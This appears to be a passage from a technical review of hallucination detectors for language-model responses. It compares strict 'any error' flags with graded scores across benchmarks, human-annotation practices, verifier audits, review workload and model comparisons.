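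Yu and colleagues tested it on two re-annotated versions of RAGTruth, the collection of responses based on sources. RAGTruth++ has 408 responses and RAGTruth-Enhance has 2,675. The strongest of the other detectors was Vectara's commercial detector, which reads the whole source and response and returns one graded consistency score. Yu and colleagues flagged responses that scored below 0.5, the threshold Vectara recommends. They also ran LettuceDetect, a trained model that marks unsupported words.

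| Detector | RAGTruth++: precision / recall / F1 | RAGTruth-Enhance: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 0.845 / 0.718 / 0.776 | 0.781 / 0.920 / 0.845 |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 0.808 / 0.983 / 0.887 | 0.663 / 0.992 / 0.795 |
| Vectara, cut at 0.5 | 1.000 / 0.269 / 0.424 | 0.894 / 0.608 / 0.724 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.921 / 0.233 / 0.371 | 0.907 / 0.545 / 0.681 |

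RT4CHART has the best F1 on both collections because it finds far more of the hallucinated responses. On RAGTruth-Enhance, relabeling increased the number of responses marked as hallucinated by a factor of about 1.68, to roughly 59% of all responses. Flagging every response would therefore give an F1 of 0.74. RT4CHART clearly beats that score, while Vectara's detector falls just short of it. However, RT4CHART wrongly flags about 37% of the faithful responses, compared with only about 10% for Vectara's detector.

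On RAGTruth++, it is less certain how RT4CHART compares with flagging every response. The results with GLM-4.7 imply that at most 82% of the responses are hallucinated. If the true share is above 63%, flagging every response would beat RT4CHART with its default judge.

Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 as the judge lowered RT4CHART's F1 on RAGTruth-Enhance from 0.845 to 0.795. Yu and colleagues describe performance as broadly stable, but at a base rate of 59%, the share of faithful responses wrongly flagged rose from about 37% to more than 70%. GLM-4.7 appears to be a stricter judge, and an "any error" rule magnifies the effect because one extra rejected claim is enough to flag a response. On RAGTruth++, the same change raised F1 by 0.11, so a test on that dataset alone would have suggested a clear improvement.

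Window size matters for a similar reason. With 25-sentence windows that overlap by 10 sentences, precision on RAGTruth-Enhance was 0.772 in this series of tests. With 15-sentence windows and the same overlap, precision fell to 0.636 while recall stayed close to 0.9, giving an F1 of 0.743, about what flagging everything would give. Each short window omits more context, and a 60-sentence source needs ten of them but only four of the longer ones, so each claim is checked against more passages that could seem to contradict it. Reducing the overlap of the short windows from 10 sentences to 5, which also reduces their number, raised precision to 0.679. Windows of 35 sentences did about as well as windows of 25.

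The second check against the full source helped mainly by finding more unsupported claims. Removing it lowered recall on both collections (to 0.655 and 0.881) but slightly raised precision (to 0.851 and 0.811), so overall the check added more false alarms than it removed.

The way RT4CHART extracts claims also affects the balance between precision and recall. By default, it splits the response sentence by sentence. When it instead read the whole response before listing the claims, precision rose and recall fell on all three types of task. For summaries, precision rose from 0.668 to 0.716 and recall fell from 0.829 to 0.770. Yu and colleagues conclude that sentence-by-sentence splitting is better at finding local errors, while reading the whole response first is more conservative.

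RT4CHART is much worse at identifying the type of error than at detecting one. In detecting responses that contain a contradiction, its precision was 0.629 and its recall 0.409. This matters little under its own rule, which flags a response whether the judge labels the bad claim contradicted or unsupported. But a cutoff that used these verdicts to flag only contradictions would miss about three in five of the responses that contain one, and more than a third of the responses it flagged would contain none. A single direct prompt to GPT-4o mini did worse, with a precision of 0.420 and a recall of 0.275.

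### Separating the rule from the rest of the detector

The gap between RT4CHART and Vectara's detector doesn't show that a strict rule works better than a graded score, because the detectors differ in other ways too. RT4CHART uses a general-purpose language model and checks claims one at a time, while Vectara's detector is a dedicated scorer that reads everything in one pass. When Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to mark the hallucinated passages of a response directly, without claims or windows, it reached an F1 of 0.727 on RAGTruth++. This is 0.05 below the full RT4CHART and 0.30 above Vectara's detector, so most of the gap remains without claims and windows. The direct prompt doesn't test a graded score either, since one marked passage is enough to count the response as hallucinated.

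The results also depend on the threshold used for each graded score. Vectara's detector had a precision of 1.000 on RAGTruth++, so it raised no false alarms. A looser threshold would probably have caught many more hallucinated responses with only a few false alarms, but Yu and colleagues report only the recommended threshold. The whole-article check in the HallDetect tests, with a precision of 0.833, also had room for a looser threshold, and its best F1 could be higher than the reported 0.638. A fair comparison would show each graded score at several thresholds, or at least at one chosen on separate data.

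Tang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of checking a response in pieces. They asked GPT-4 whether each sentence of a summary was consistent with the source, and counted the summary as inconsistent if any sentence failed. They also asked GPT-4 for a single verdict on the whole summary. Averaged over four groups of summaries, GPT-4's balanced accuracy was 75.1% with sentence verdicts and 65.8% with the single verdict. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained less from sentence verdicts, rising from 59.4% to 63.6%, and did worse with them in one group. AlignScore, a specialised checker with a graded score, averaged 68.2% with a threshold chosen on separate data, which is below GPT-4's result with sentence verdicts but above its result with the single verdict.

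This evidence favours sentence-level checking with an "any error" rule over a single yes-or-no question. It doesn't show that the rule is better than a graded combination of the same sentence verdicts, because Tang and colleagues didn't test one. The models are also old, and the summaries were short, averaging 2.7 sentences.

Short summaries helped keep false alarms down. In interview summaries about a main topic, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 1.4% of faithful sentences and 3.5% of faithful summaries. With an average of 2.7 sentences per summary, independent errors would have produced a summary rate of 3.7%. For topics that the interviews barely covered, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 5.7% of faithful sentences and 12.5% of faithful summaries, somewhat below the 15% expected if errors were independent.

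### A verifier that ranks well and flags too much

All these rules depend on verdicts on individual claims, which response-level tests don't check. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) checked such verdicts against RAGTruth's original human annotations in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which studies how to repair responses by deleting, replacing or rewriting unsupported claims.

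A fine-tuned Llama-2 detector flagged 916 of 2,700 responses. A rule-based program split these into 7,926 claims, and a second model, Qwen-2.5-32B, estimated the probability that the source supported each claim. Claims below 0.50 went to repair. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 of the claims to exact positions in the text. They counted 1,206 of these as unsupported because they overlapped passages that annotators had marked as hallucinated.

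The verifier ranked the claims well, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.881, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. But at the threshold of 0.50, its precision was only 0.401, at a recall of 0.858. Precision was low because there were almost five supported claims for every unsupported one, and the verifier wrongly flagged 27% of the supported claims. This produced 1,549 false alarms, compared with 1,035 correct flags. Flagging only claims with a support probability below 0.10 helped a little, raising precision to 0.464 but lowering recall to 0.789.

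The same threshold also affected tasks differently. The verifier sent 49.6% of claims to repair in question answering, but only 34.3% in summarization. The median support probability was 0.562 for answers and 0.971 for summaries, so a typical claim in an answer was close to the threshold.

The repair results show how an "any error" rule performs with such verdicts, because the program edited a response whenever at least one claim failed. It edited 98.1% of the 740 responses that annotators had marked as hallucinated and 83.5% of the 176 marked as clean. If each edit is treated as a flag, precision is 0.83 in a group where 81% of the responses are hallucinated, and F1 is 0.90, compared with 0.89 for flagging every response. The claim scores contain a good deal of information about which claims are unsupported, but the verdict on the whole response retains almost none of it.

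The study may understate the verifier's accuracy for two reasons. The first detector had already flagged the 176 clean responses, so they are probably harder to judge than most faithful responses. Later re-annotation also showed that the original RAGTruth annotations miss many hallucinations, so some of the apparent false alarms may be correct. Mulakkayala and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the edits to clean responses removed real errors or damaged sound text.

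### Flags that an expert checked by hand

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) checked the flags more closely, with a manual audit of every claim that the verifier rejected on its first pass. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and compared each claim with five passages from the guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology. It labelled each claim supported, refuted or unverifiable, and only refuted claims counted as flagged. Masimov and colleagues repeated the process three times with each of four ways of searching the guidelines.

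| Audit result | Flagged claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The guideline agrees with the claim, and the verifier was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| Another medical source supports the claim, and the guideline doesn't contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Masimov and colleagues count only the first group as true hallucinations. By that standard, precision ranged from 44.7% to 50.6% depending on the search method, and the best method searched only the guideline section the question was about. Claims that follow a different version conflict with the source the verifier was given, so a strict faithfulness standard would count them too. That would raise overall precision from 47% to 53% but leave the 235 plain verifier errors.

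The verifier can make many of these errors even if it rarely flags a sound claim. It accepted 14,274 claims and flagged 606. Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of the accepted claims were wrong, based on a practising internist's review of 100 of them without seeing the verifier's verdicts. On these figures, the verifier wrongly flagged less than 2% of the claims that agreed with the guideline. Because real contradictions were rare, these mistakes still made up 39% of the flags.

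The verifier was also inconsistent between runs. Of the 59 distinct hallucinations the audit confirmed, a single run caught 36% to 41%, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. True recall must be lower, because the 59 include only hallucinations that at least one run had flagged. Flagging a claim if any of three runs rejects it adds a second "any error" rule to the first. This finds more hallucinations, but it also collects the false alarms from every run.

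Requiring two verifiers to agree can make flags more reliable. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 recheck the 606 flagged claims against the same passages. It confirmed 234 of the 284 true hallucinations but also repeated 113 of the smaller model's 235 errors. Flagging only claims that fail with both models would raise precision from 47% to 61% but miss 18% of those true hallucinations. The improvement is limited because the two models often make the same mistakes. Agreement between search methods also helped identify true hallucinations. Claims that failed under all four methods were true hallucinations 56% of the time, compared with 26% for claims that failed under only one.

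In this study, the verifier's false alarms also made some answers worse. When the verifier refuted a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer until the verifier refuted no more claims, up to a limit of three attempts. If the refuted claim was correct, the rewrite sometimes replaced it with a false one. Masimov and colleagues counted 49 real errors in the final answers, 17 of which came from corrections. Even so, only 1.7% of the final answers contained a real error of the kind the audit could detect.

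The results may not carry over to other fields. One internist confirmed all the true hallucinations, and guidelines full of numerical limits are unusually hard to check. Two thirds of the confirmed hallucinations were slightly wrong thresholds or recommendations stated too strongly or too weakly, and a verifier can easily misjudge those in either direction.

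## Whether human labels follow the "any error" rule

Precision and recall measure agreement with human labels. If annotators let a small error pass and a detector flags it, the flag counts as a false alarm even though it is correct. In some test sets, the creators computed the labels using the "any error" rule. In others, the labels depend on how an annotator weighed one bad sentence against several good ones.

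### From sentence votes to response labels

For QAGS-CNN/DM, one of HallDetect's test sets, crowd workers labelled individual sentences rather than whole summaries. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, showed workers an article and one summary sentence at a time, and asked whether the sentence was consistent with the article. Three workers judged each summary. Wang and colleagues took the majority vote on each sentence and averaged the results, so a summary with one inconsistent sentence out of three scored 0.67. *TRUE* later replaced this graded score with a yes-or-no label, under which a summary is consistent only if every sentence was voted consistent.

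Oukelmoun and colleagues report using response-level labels for this dataset but don't say how they derived them. They probably used the strict conversion, since its base rate of 51.9% fits their results for the baseline that flagged nearly everything.

A strict conversion magnifies annotators' mistakes, just as a strict detector magnifies a verifier's. Suppose each worker wrongly rejects 10% of sound sentences, independently of the others. The majority vote then wrongly rejects 2.8% of them, and about 8% of faithful three-sentence summaries are labeled hallucinated. Agreement between the QAGS workers was only moderate, with Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

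A summary's label can also depend on whether a benchmark counts votes by sentence or by summary. FRANK, another collection of summaries, has three annotators per summary. *TRUE* takes the majority vote on each sentence and then requires every sentence to pass. According to *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026), the AggreFact benchmark uses the same annotations but counts a summary as faithful if most annotators found no error in it. Suppose one annotator rejects only the first sentence, another rejects only the second, and the third accepts everything. Each sentence passes by two votes to one, so the summary is faithful under the rule in *TRUE*, but it is hallucinated under AggreFact's rule because two of the three annotators found an error.

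### Do annotators average?

Zhang and colleagues suspected that people who give one label to a whole summary accept it when most of it is right. To test this, they had five open-weight language models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, judge each sentence of the texts in four benchmarks. They combined each model's verdicts on a text into two scores. The minimum is 1 if every sentence passed and 0 otherwise, as the "any error" rule requires, and the average is the share of sentences that passed. They measured how closely each score correlated with the benchmark's own label, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlations in this table are averages over the five judges.

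| Benchmark | Texts | Minimum | Average | Judges for which the average fits better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 5 of 5 |

The average fits the labels better for every judge on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval. On the other two benchmarks, most of the differences are smaller than the margin of error of either correlation, but the labels may still break the "any error" rule. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN with a perfect judge, the average led by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from annotators who accepted any summary with at least half its sentences faithful.

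But the two benchmarks with clear results are poor tests of how people label whole summaries. HaluEval's creators treated the reference summaries of news articles as faithful and had ChatGPT write hallucinated versions, so no annotator weighed good sentences against bad ones. In AggreFact-Other, 357 of the 644 texts come from a collection in which experts rated single claims from answers to questions. A program then split these claims into "sentences", often leaving fragments that can't be checked alone.

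Results for the maximum, which accepts a text if even one sentence passes, also suggest that something other than averaging affects AggreFact-Other. Zhang and colleagues included the maximum as a sanity check and describe its correlations as consistently weaker. On AggreFact-Other, however, it fits the labels better than the minimum for all five judges, and better than the average for two. A likely explanation is that the judges often failed fragments of sound claims, since experts are unlikely to have accepted claims because one half was right.

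### Judge mistakes can look like averaging

A judge's wrong verdict on one sentence changes the minimum score much more than the average. Such mistakes therefore weaken the minimum's correlation with human labels more, so the average could fit those labels better even if the annotators always followed the "any error" rule.

Zhang and colleagues test whether annotators strictly followed the "any error" rule by using a bound on the judge's error rate. They assume that sentences are faithful independently and with the same probability, and that the judge is equally likely to err on faithful and unfaithful sentences. If the annotators are strict and the judge is perfect, the minimum sentence score equals the human label, so their correlation is 1. As the judge's error rate rises, the minimum and the average both correlate less with the human label, and in some datasets the two correlations eventually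 meet. If the judge's error rate is below that point and the average still fits the labels at least as well as the minimum, the annotators weren't strict.

Their formulas give these correlations for three-sentence summaries in which 80% of sentences are faithful and the annotators are strict:

| Judge's error rate per sentence | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
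| 15% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.46 |

With an error rate of 20%, the test would wrongly suggest that these strict annotators had averaged.

For the real benchmarks, the limit is 17.5% on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other. On DiverSumm and HaluEval, the minimum stays ahead at any error rate below 50%. To estimate the judges' error rates, an annotator labelled every sentence in 25 randomly chosen texts from each benchmark. The estimates were 12% to 16% on AggreFact-CNN and 14% to 29% on AggreFact-Other, all below the limits.

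The samples are too small to settle the question. Zhang and colleagues write that every confidence interval also lies below its limit, but their table contradicts this. On AggreFact-CNN, the intervals for all five judges extend past the 17.5% limit, with upper ends between 22% and 26%. On AggreFact-Other, three of the five extend past the limit. The annotator marked 54% of the sampled sentences from AggreFact-Other as unclear or fragments, which left only 28 for estimating the error rates. The limits are also uncertain because they depend on the share of faithful sentences in the same samples.

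The independence assumption is also doubtful, since real hallucinations tend to cluster in the same responses. HaluEval is the most clearly under the bound, but its labels don't come from annotators.

### Errors in summaries labelled faithful

Direct inspection gives better evidence that the labels miss errors. Zhang and colleagues looked for texts that a benchmark labelled faithful even though all five judges failed at least one sentence. An annotator then checked sentences that all five had failed, in up to 25 of these texts per benchmark.

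| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" texts with such a disagreement | Failed sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The annotators confirmed 61 of 78 sentences as errors, found 6 faithful and called 11 unclear. They were among the paper's authors, and they could tell what the judges had decided because they labeled only sentences that all five judges had failed. The 2% for AggreFact-CNN suggests that such errors are rare in its news summaries. Many of its labels were already strict. For 300 of its summaries, for example, the label is unfaithful if annotators marked even one error.

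Annotators who passed a summary with a confirmed error may have overlooked the error rather than averaged. If they notice each error independently 70% of the time, they will pass 30% of summaries with one error but only about 3% of those with three, which looks much like leniency towards mostly correct summaries. Some annotators may also have seen an error and not counted it. One confirmed error in AggreFact-CNN is a line left over from the web page that tells readers to click for the latest Manchester United news. A detector that flags this line is right under a strict rule, but few readers would call it a hallucination.

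A sentence labelled faithful can also contain an error. Zhang and colleagues split sentences from TofuEval and MSumBench, another collection with human labels for each sentence, into about five claims each. For all five judges on both collections, the average of the claim verdicts fitted the sentence label better than the minimum did. They didn't calculate a limit on judge error for this test, and the judges made many mistakes. All five judges rejected the same claim in 13.9% of the TofuEval sentences labelled faithful, but a manual check confirmed only 4 of 10 such cases. In MSumBench, the share was 9.8%, and the check confirmed 5 of 10. In one confirmed case, the sentence gave a council resolution's number as 20-0386 instead of 21-0386.

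Hidden errors of this kind can explain only a few of HallDetect's false alarms on TofuEval. If 4 in 10 is typical, about 6% of the TofuEval sentences labelled faithful contain an error that all five judges find. Assuming a base rate of 19%, relabelling these sentences would raise HallDetect's best precision from 0.22 to at most about 0.28.

### Probabilities rank better than yes-or-no verdicts

The judges' verdicts so far were hard labels, either 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues also recorded soft scores, meaning the probability that the model would answer 1 rather than 0. Under the minimum, soft scores had the higher AUROC in all 20 combinations of judge and benchmark. Averaged over the five judges, the AUROC figures are:

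| Benchmark | Minimum, hard | Minimum, soft | Average, hard | Average, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| DiverSumm | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| HaluEval | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

With hard labels, the minimum over a text's sentences can take only two values, so most texts tie. Soft scores break the ties while still scoring each text by its worst sentence.

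Soft scores also remove most of the average's advantage in ranking. The minimum then does at least as well as the average in 12 of the 15 combinations outside HaluEval. This weakens the case that annotators average, because labels based on an average should favour the average in ranking too. With soft scores, the average still has the higher correlation for every judge on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval.

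### Errors that nobody marked

RAGTruth's annotators marked individual hallucinated passages, which should leave less room for overall impressions, but they still missed most of these passages. Yu and colleagues report that when two annotators independently reviewed 408 of RAGTruth's answers and summaries to create RAGTruth++, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865, or from about one for every five responses to about two per response.

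According to a blog post by Greyling, two original annotators labelled each RAGTruth response and agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of passages. But two annotators can agree that a response has no errors because both missed the same one.

When annotators miss an error, a detector that correctly flags the response appears to raise a false alarm. Suppose 590 of 1,000 responses are hallucinated, but annotators found errors in only 350 of them. Suppose also that a detector flags 90% of the hallucinated responses, whether or not annotators found the error, and 30% of the faithful ones.

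| | Complete labels | Incomplete labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that count as correct | 531 | 315 |
| Flags that count as false alarms | 123 | 339 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Share of "faithful" responses flagged | 30% | 52% |

The detector makes the same 654 flags in both columns. Its recall doesn't change here because it catches marked and unmarked errors equally often. In practice, annotators probably miss the subtler errors, which detectors miss too, so incomplete labels can make recall look higher than it is.

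The numbers in this example are close to those for RAGTruth-Enhance, Yu and colleagues' revision of 2,675 responses. A language model's judgements differed from the original annotations in 1,546 cases, which two of the authors then reviewed. They found at least one hallucination in each of 676 responses that had no marked passages. Many of the errors they added are small. In one source, for example, an illness affected 100 people (95 passengers and 5 crew), while the response gives 100 passengers and 5 crew.

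Those 676 make up almost two fifths of the responses originally labelled faithful, so results based on the original labels may change considerably after relabelling. The false alarms that Liu, Xue and colleagues counted for GPT-6 Sol on RAGTruth could include many correct flags. If so, the cheaper method pplx, which flagged far fewer of the "faithful" responses, would have missed most of the newly found hallucinations.

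The revised labels also have weaknesses. Yu and colleagues checked 70 of the other 1,129 responses, found more than 98% correct, and left all 1,129 unchanged, so errors that both the model and the original annotators missed are still unmarked. A language model also chose which cases they reviewed, and this may favour detectors that use a language model as the judge, such as RT4CHART.

### When only contradictions and falsehoods count

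Even complete labels can follow a different rule from the detector's about which claims count as errors. Valjakka and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 300 of the 900 answers that three small models wrote to 300 questions. A human annotator marked an answer as hallucinated if it contradicted the short reference answer or made a false specific claim about the world, but accepted true additions. The annotator marked 401 of the 900 answers as hallucinated.

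Seven language-model judges labelled the answers twice. One prompt told them to count anything the reference didn't support, and the other told them to count only contradicted or false claims. These are the totals for five of the judges:

| Judge | False alarms: unsupported claims count | False alarms: only contradicted or false claims count | Misses: unsupported claims count | Misses: only contradicted or false claims count |
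|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 76 | 4 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 58 | 15 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 54 | 43 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 | 95 | 48 | 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 26 | 108 | 260 |

For GPT-5.4, the narrower definition raised precision from 0.51 to 0.82 and lowered recall from 0.99 to 0.88. Claude Opus 4.7's results changed much less because it had already accepted many true additions under the first prompt. Llama-3-8B overcorrected and missed well over half of the hallucinated answers.

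The second prompt was also longer and more structured, so Valjakka and colleagues tested the two differences separately with GPT-5-mini. Adding structure to the first prompt didn't improve it, and shortening the second didn't make it worse. They also removed the extra material from answers and judged the answers again with the first prompt. The false-alarm rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, which confirms that true additions had caused many of the false alarms.

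An entailment model has no prompt to change. A large one, with the reference as the source and a threshold of 0.5 on the support probability, flagged 468 of the 499 sound answers and missed only 6 hallucinated ones. Most of those 468 flags would be correct in a test of faithfulness to the reference.

Creators of source-based benchmarks face the same choice when they convert labels. *TRUE* counts a claim as inconsistent even if the evidence is only insufficient, which suits detectors like HallDetect that also flag unsupported claims. Each such claim would count as a miss for a detector that flags only contradictions. *TRUE*'s definition of consistency excludes chit-chat, but its conversion also marks generic replies in one dialogue collection as inconsistent. A detector that ignores small talk would therefore lose recall on that collection.

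## Choosing between a flag and a graded score

A strict flag works well for deciding whether to block a response when one false statement can do serious harm and the verdicts on claims are reliable. Reviewers also need a ranking and the evidence behind each failed claim. Comparing models requires both the share of claims that are false and the share of responses that contain a false claim. In training, a strict pass-or-fail reward has done better than a graded one, but the likely reasons mostly don't apply to auditing finished responses.

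### Blocking or releasing a response

A company that checks responses before users see them needs a yes-or-no rule, because it must either release or withhold each one. The rule should be strict if a single false statement can ruin the response. For example, an answer about appealing a court decision may describe the forms, fees and grounds for appeal correctly but give the deadline as 60 days instead of 30. A reader who relies on that deadline may lose the right to appeal. If the answer's other nine claims are correct, it will usually pass a rule based on the average score. The correct claims may even add to the harm, because a reader who checks two or three of them has more reason to trust the deadline.

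Medical answers carry the same risk. Masimov and colleagues confirmed errors in answers about heart disease, and many were just as small, such as a slightly wrong threshold.

The main argument against a strict flag is the work it creates. In their tests on RAGTruth, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol and the much cheaper pplx were equally accurate on average but made opposite mistakes. Applied to 1,000 responses of which 50 are hallucinated, their error rates give the following workload, assuming that a person spends five minutes on each flag:

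| Judge | Flags | Correct flags | Hallucinated responses missed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 321 | 47 | 3 | 27 |
| pplx | 65 | 34 | 16 | 5 |

GPT-6 Sol catches 13 more hallucinated responses, but each one requires about 20 extra reviews. A hospital might accept that, but a shop answering questions about returns probably wouldn't. Only one in seven of GPT-6 Sol's flags is correct, and a reviewer who keeps dismissing false flags may start to skim. A third judge, GPT-6 Luna, missed only 2% of the hallucinated responses but wrongly flagged 70% of the others, so reviewers would have to check more than 700 of the 1,000 responses.

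The extra reviews help catch responses with exactly one error, which matters for blocking. A strict rule is most useful for these responses, since a graded score usually catches those with many errors. On RAGTruth, pplx, the cheaper judge, caught 96% of the responses with three or more marked hallucinations but only 57% of those with one. GPT-6 Sol caught 91% of those with one.

A strict rule also penalises long answers, even if the checker never makes a mistake. Suppose one model writes four-claim answers in which 4% of claims are false, and another writes twenty-claim answers in which 2% are. If the errors are independent, a strict rule withholds 15% of the short answers and 33% of the long ones, although each claim in a long answer is half as likely to be false.

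The easiest way to get more answers past a strict flag is to shorten them, which can remove exceptions and warnings as well as padding. If an answer about a painkiller leaves out the risk to people with stomach ulcers, a detector that checks only the claims in the response will not catch the omission. In medicine and law, where the case for a strict flag is strongest, omissions can do as much harm as errors.

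A system can warn about a problem instead of withholding the whole response. HaluGate, the detector in vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, checks responses against data that the model has just looked up. When it finds a problem, it can block the response, insert a warning into it, attach a warning that only other software reads, or just log the result. A company could block responses that contradict the source on a dose, a price or a deadline, and add a warning for lesser problems. The exact threshold for blocking then depends on how harmful misses are compared with false alarms.

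A rule that blocks only contradictions needs a verifier that can recognise them, but RT4CHART's judge missed most of the responses that contained one. The verifier's mistakes on single claims also affect any strict rule, and such mistakes were common among the rejected claims in the two audits described earlier.

### Giving reviewers something to work from

A reviewer needs to know which response to open first, which claim to look at and what to compare it with. A flag alone provides none of this. Even if a strict rule decides which responses enter the review queue, the detector should keep a graded score to sort them and avoid ties.

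For each failed claim, the detector should also record the passage the verdict was based on. The reviewer can then often reject a verifier's mistake in seconds, for instance when the passage is about a different person or an older version of a rule.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of difficult conversations, requires models to cite a source for each factual claim. Its judge fetches the full text of the source and records separately whether the reference is correct and whether its content supports the claim. Another field marks checks that failed for technical reasons, so that a broken download isn't mistaken for missing evidence.

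One of their examples shows why the separation helps. A model cited the right paper for its claim that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. But according to that paper, the answers should not change over time. A reviewer who saw only the word "hallucination" might confirm that the paper exists and clear the claim.

HaluGate's record adds a severity level. A small model first marks the words in a response that the source doesn't seem to support. An entailment model then compares each marked passage with the source and assigns a level:

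| Relation to the source | Severity | What HaluGate does |
|---|---|---|
| The source contradicts the passage | 4 | Reports an error |
| The source neither confirms nor denies it | 2 | Reports it as unverifiable |
| The source supports it | 0 | Drops the mark as a false alarm |

In vLLM's example, a model looks up the Eiffel Tower and finds that it was built between 1887 and 1889 and is 330 metres tall, but replies that it was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate returns a flag, the two wrong passages, a count of two contradictions and a maximum severity of 4. If the model answers a factual question without looking anything up, HaluGate labels the response unverified, which separates responses it could not check from those that failed a check.

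Like a contradiction cutoff, the maximum severity doesn't distinguish one contradiction from ten, since both give 4. A reviewer can separate them by sorting by severity and then by the number of contradictions. Adding up the levels would work less well, because they are better read as an order than as quantities. Three unsupported passages would total 6 and rank above a single contradiction at 4, although nothing in vLLM's account shows that a contradiction is exactly twice as serious as an unsupported statement.

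The second step can remove false alarms but can't recover errors that the first step missed. According to vLLM, the first step alone misses nearly half of the hallucinated passages, and about a third of its marks are false alarms. A single model trained to both find errors and name their type had an F1 of 0.217, compared with 0.59 for finding errors alone. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the two steps together, so it isn't clear how many correct marks the entailment model removes.

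It is useful to report contradicted and unsupported claims separately because reviewers handle them differently. A reviewer can usually correct a contradicted claim by comparing it with the source. For an unsupported claim, the reviewer has to look for evidence elsewhere, delete the claim, or decide that it is harmless. Unsupported claims can also be much more common, as in the legal answers that Das and colleagues studied. When they are, most contradictions will be hard to find in a queue that mixes the two.

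Liu and colleagues gave their judges separate criteria for two kinds of error about the world. A response contains a factual contradiction only if reliable evidence shows that one of its claims is false, so a doubtful or unsupported claim doesn't count. It contains a factual fabrication if it presents something invented, unverifiable or disputed as established fact. A wrong date that any encyclopedia would correct is therefore a contradiction and not a fabrication. Each judge checked for the two errors separately, because a response can contain both.

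Scoring fabrications and contradictions separately showed a difference that a combined score would have hidden. In one collection, where GPT-4o had inserted a single factual error into each faulty response, all six judges' balanced accuracy was 12 to 18 percentage points higher for fabrications than for contradictions. A second collection, with errors that people had marked in real model responses, had no consistent gap, so the advantage in the first may come from how GPT-4o wrote the fabrications.

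For checking a response against a source, however, Liu and colleagues merged the two kinds. They count any substantive claim as a context inconsistency if it contradicts the source or if a reader couldn't reasonably infer it from the source. This matches RAGTruth's labels and is adequate for measuring accuracy, but a reviewer who receives a flag still has to find out whether the claim contradicts the source or just isn't supported by it.

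A second model can check the doubtful cases before a person reads any of them. Liu and colleagues used the most accurate of their cheap judges first and let the next judge decide when the first one's confidence was low. On RAGTruth, this raised balanced accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6%, slightly above GPT-6 Sol's, at a few percent or less of its cost. The method worked best when the first judge handed over 20% to 30% of the responses. A majority vote of three cheap judges did worse than the best one alone, because the two weaker judges could outvote it.

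### Comparing models

A strict rule and a graded one can give quite different pictures of the same two models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports both kinds of measure for prompts that resemble real ChatGPT use, with web browsing switched on. Hallucination here means a factual error about the world. A language model with web access extracted the claims from each response and looked for major and minor errors. OpenAI's chart gives these rates:

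| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The share of incorrect claims was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, but the share of responses with a major error was 44% lower. For gpt-5-thinking, the same two shares were 65% and 78% lower than for o3. A reader who saw only the response-level figures would think the improvement was considerably larger.

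The two measures count different units, and only the claim rate includes minor errors. A model that made fewer major errors but just as many minor ones would therefore improve far more on the response rate. GPT-4o also made more claims per response, about 7.8 compared with 6.5 for gpt-5-main, based on dividing the number of correct claims by the share that were correct. A response with fewer claims has fewer chances of containing a major error.

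If major errors were independent, the response rates would imply that 2.9% of GPT-4o's claims and 1.9% of gpt-5-main's had a major error, a drop of 36%. On that assumption, shorter responses explain a little under half of the gap between 26% and 44%, and the rest arises because a slightly smaller proportion of gpt-5-main's errors were major.

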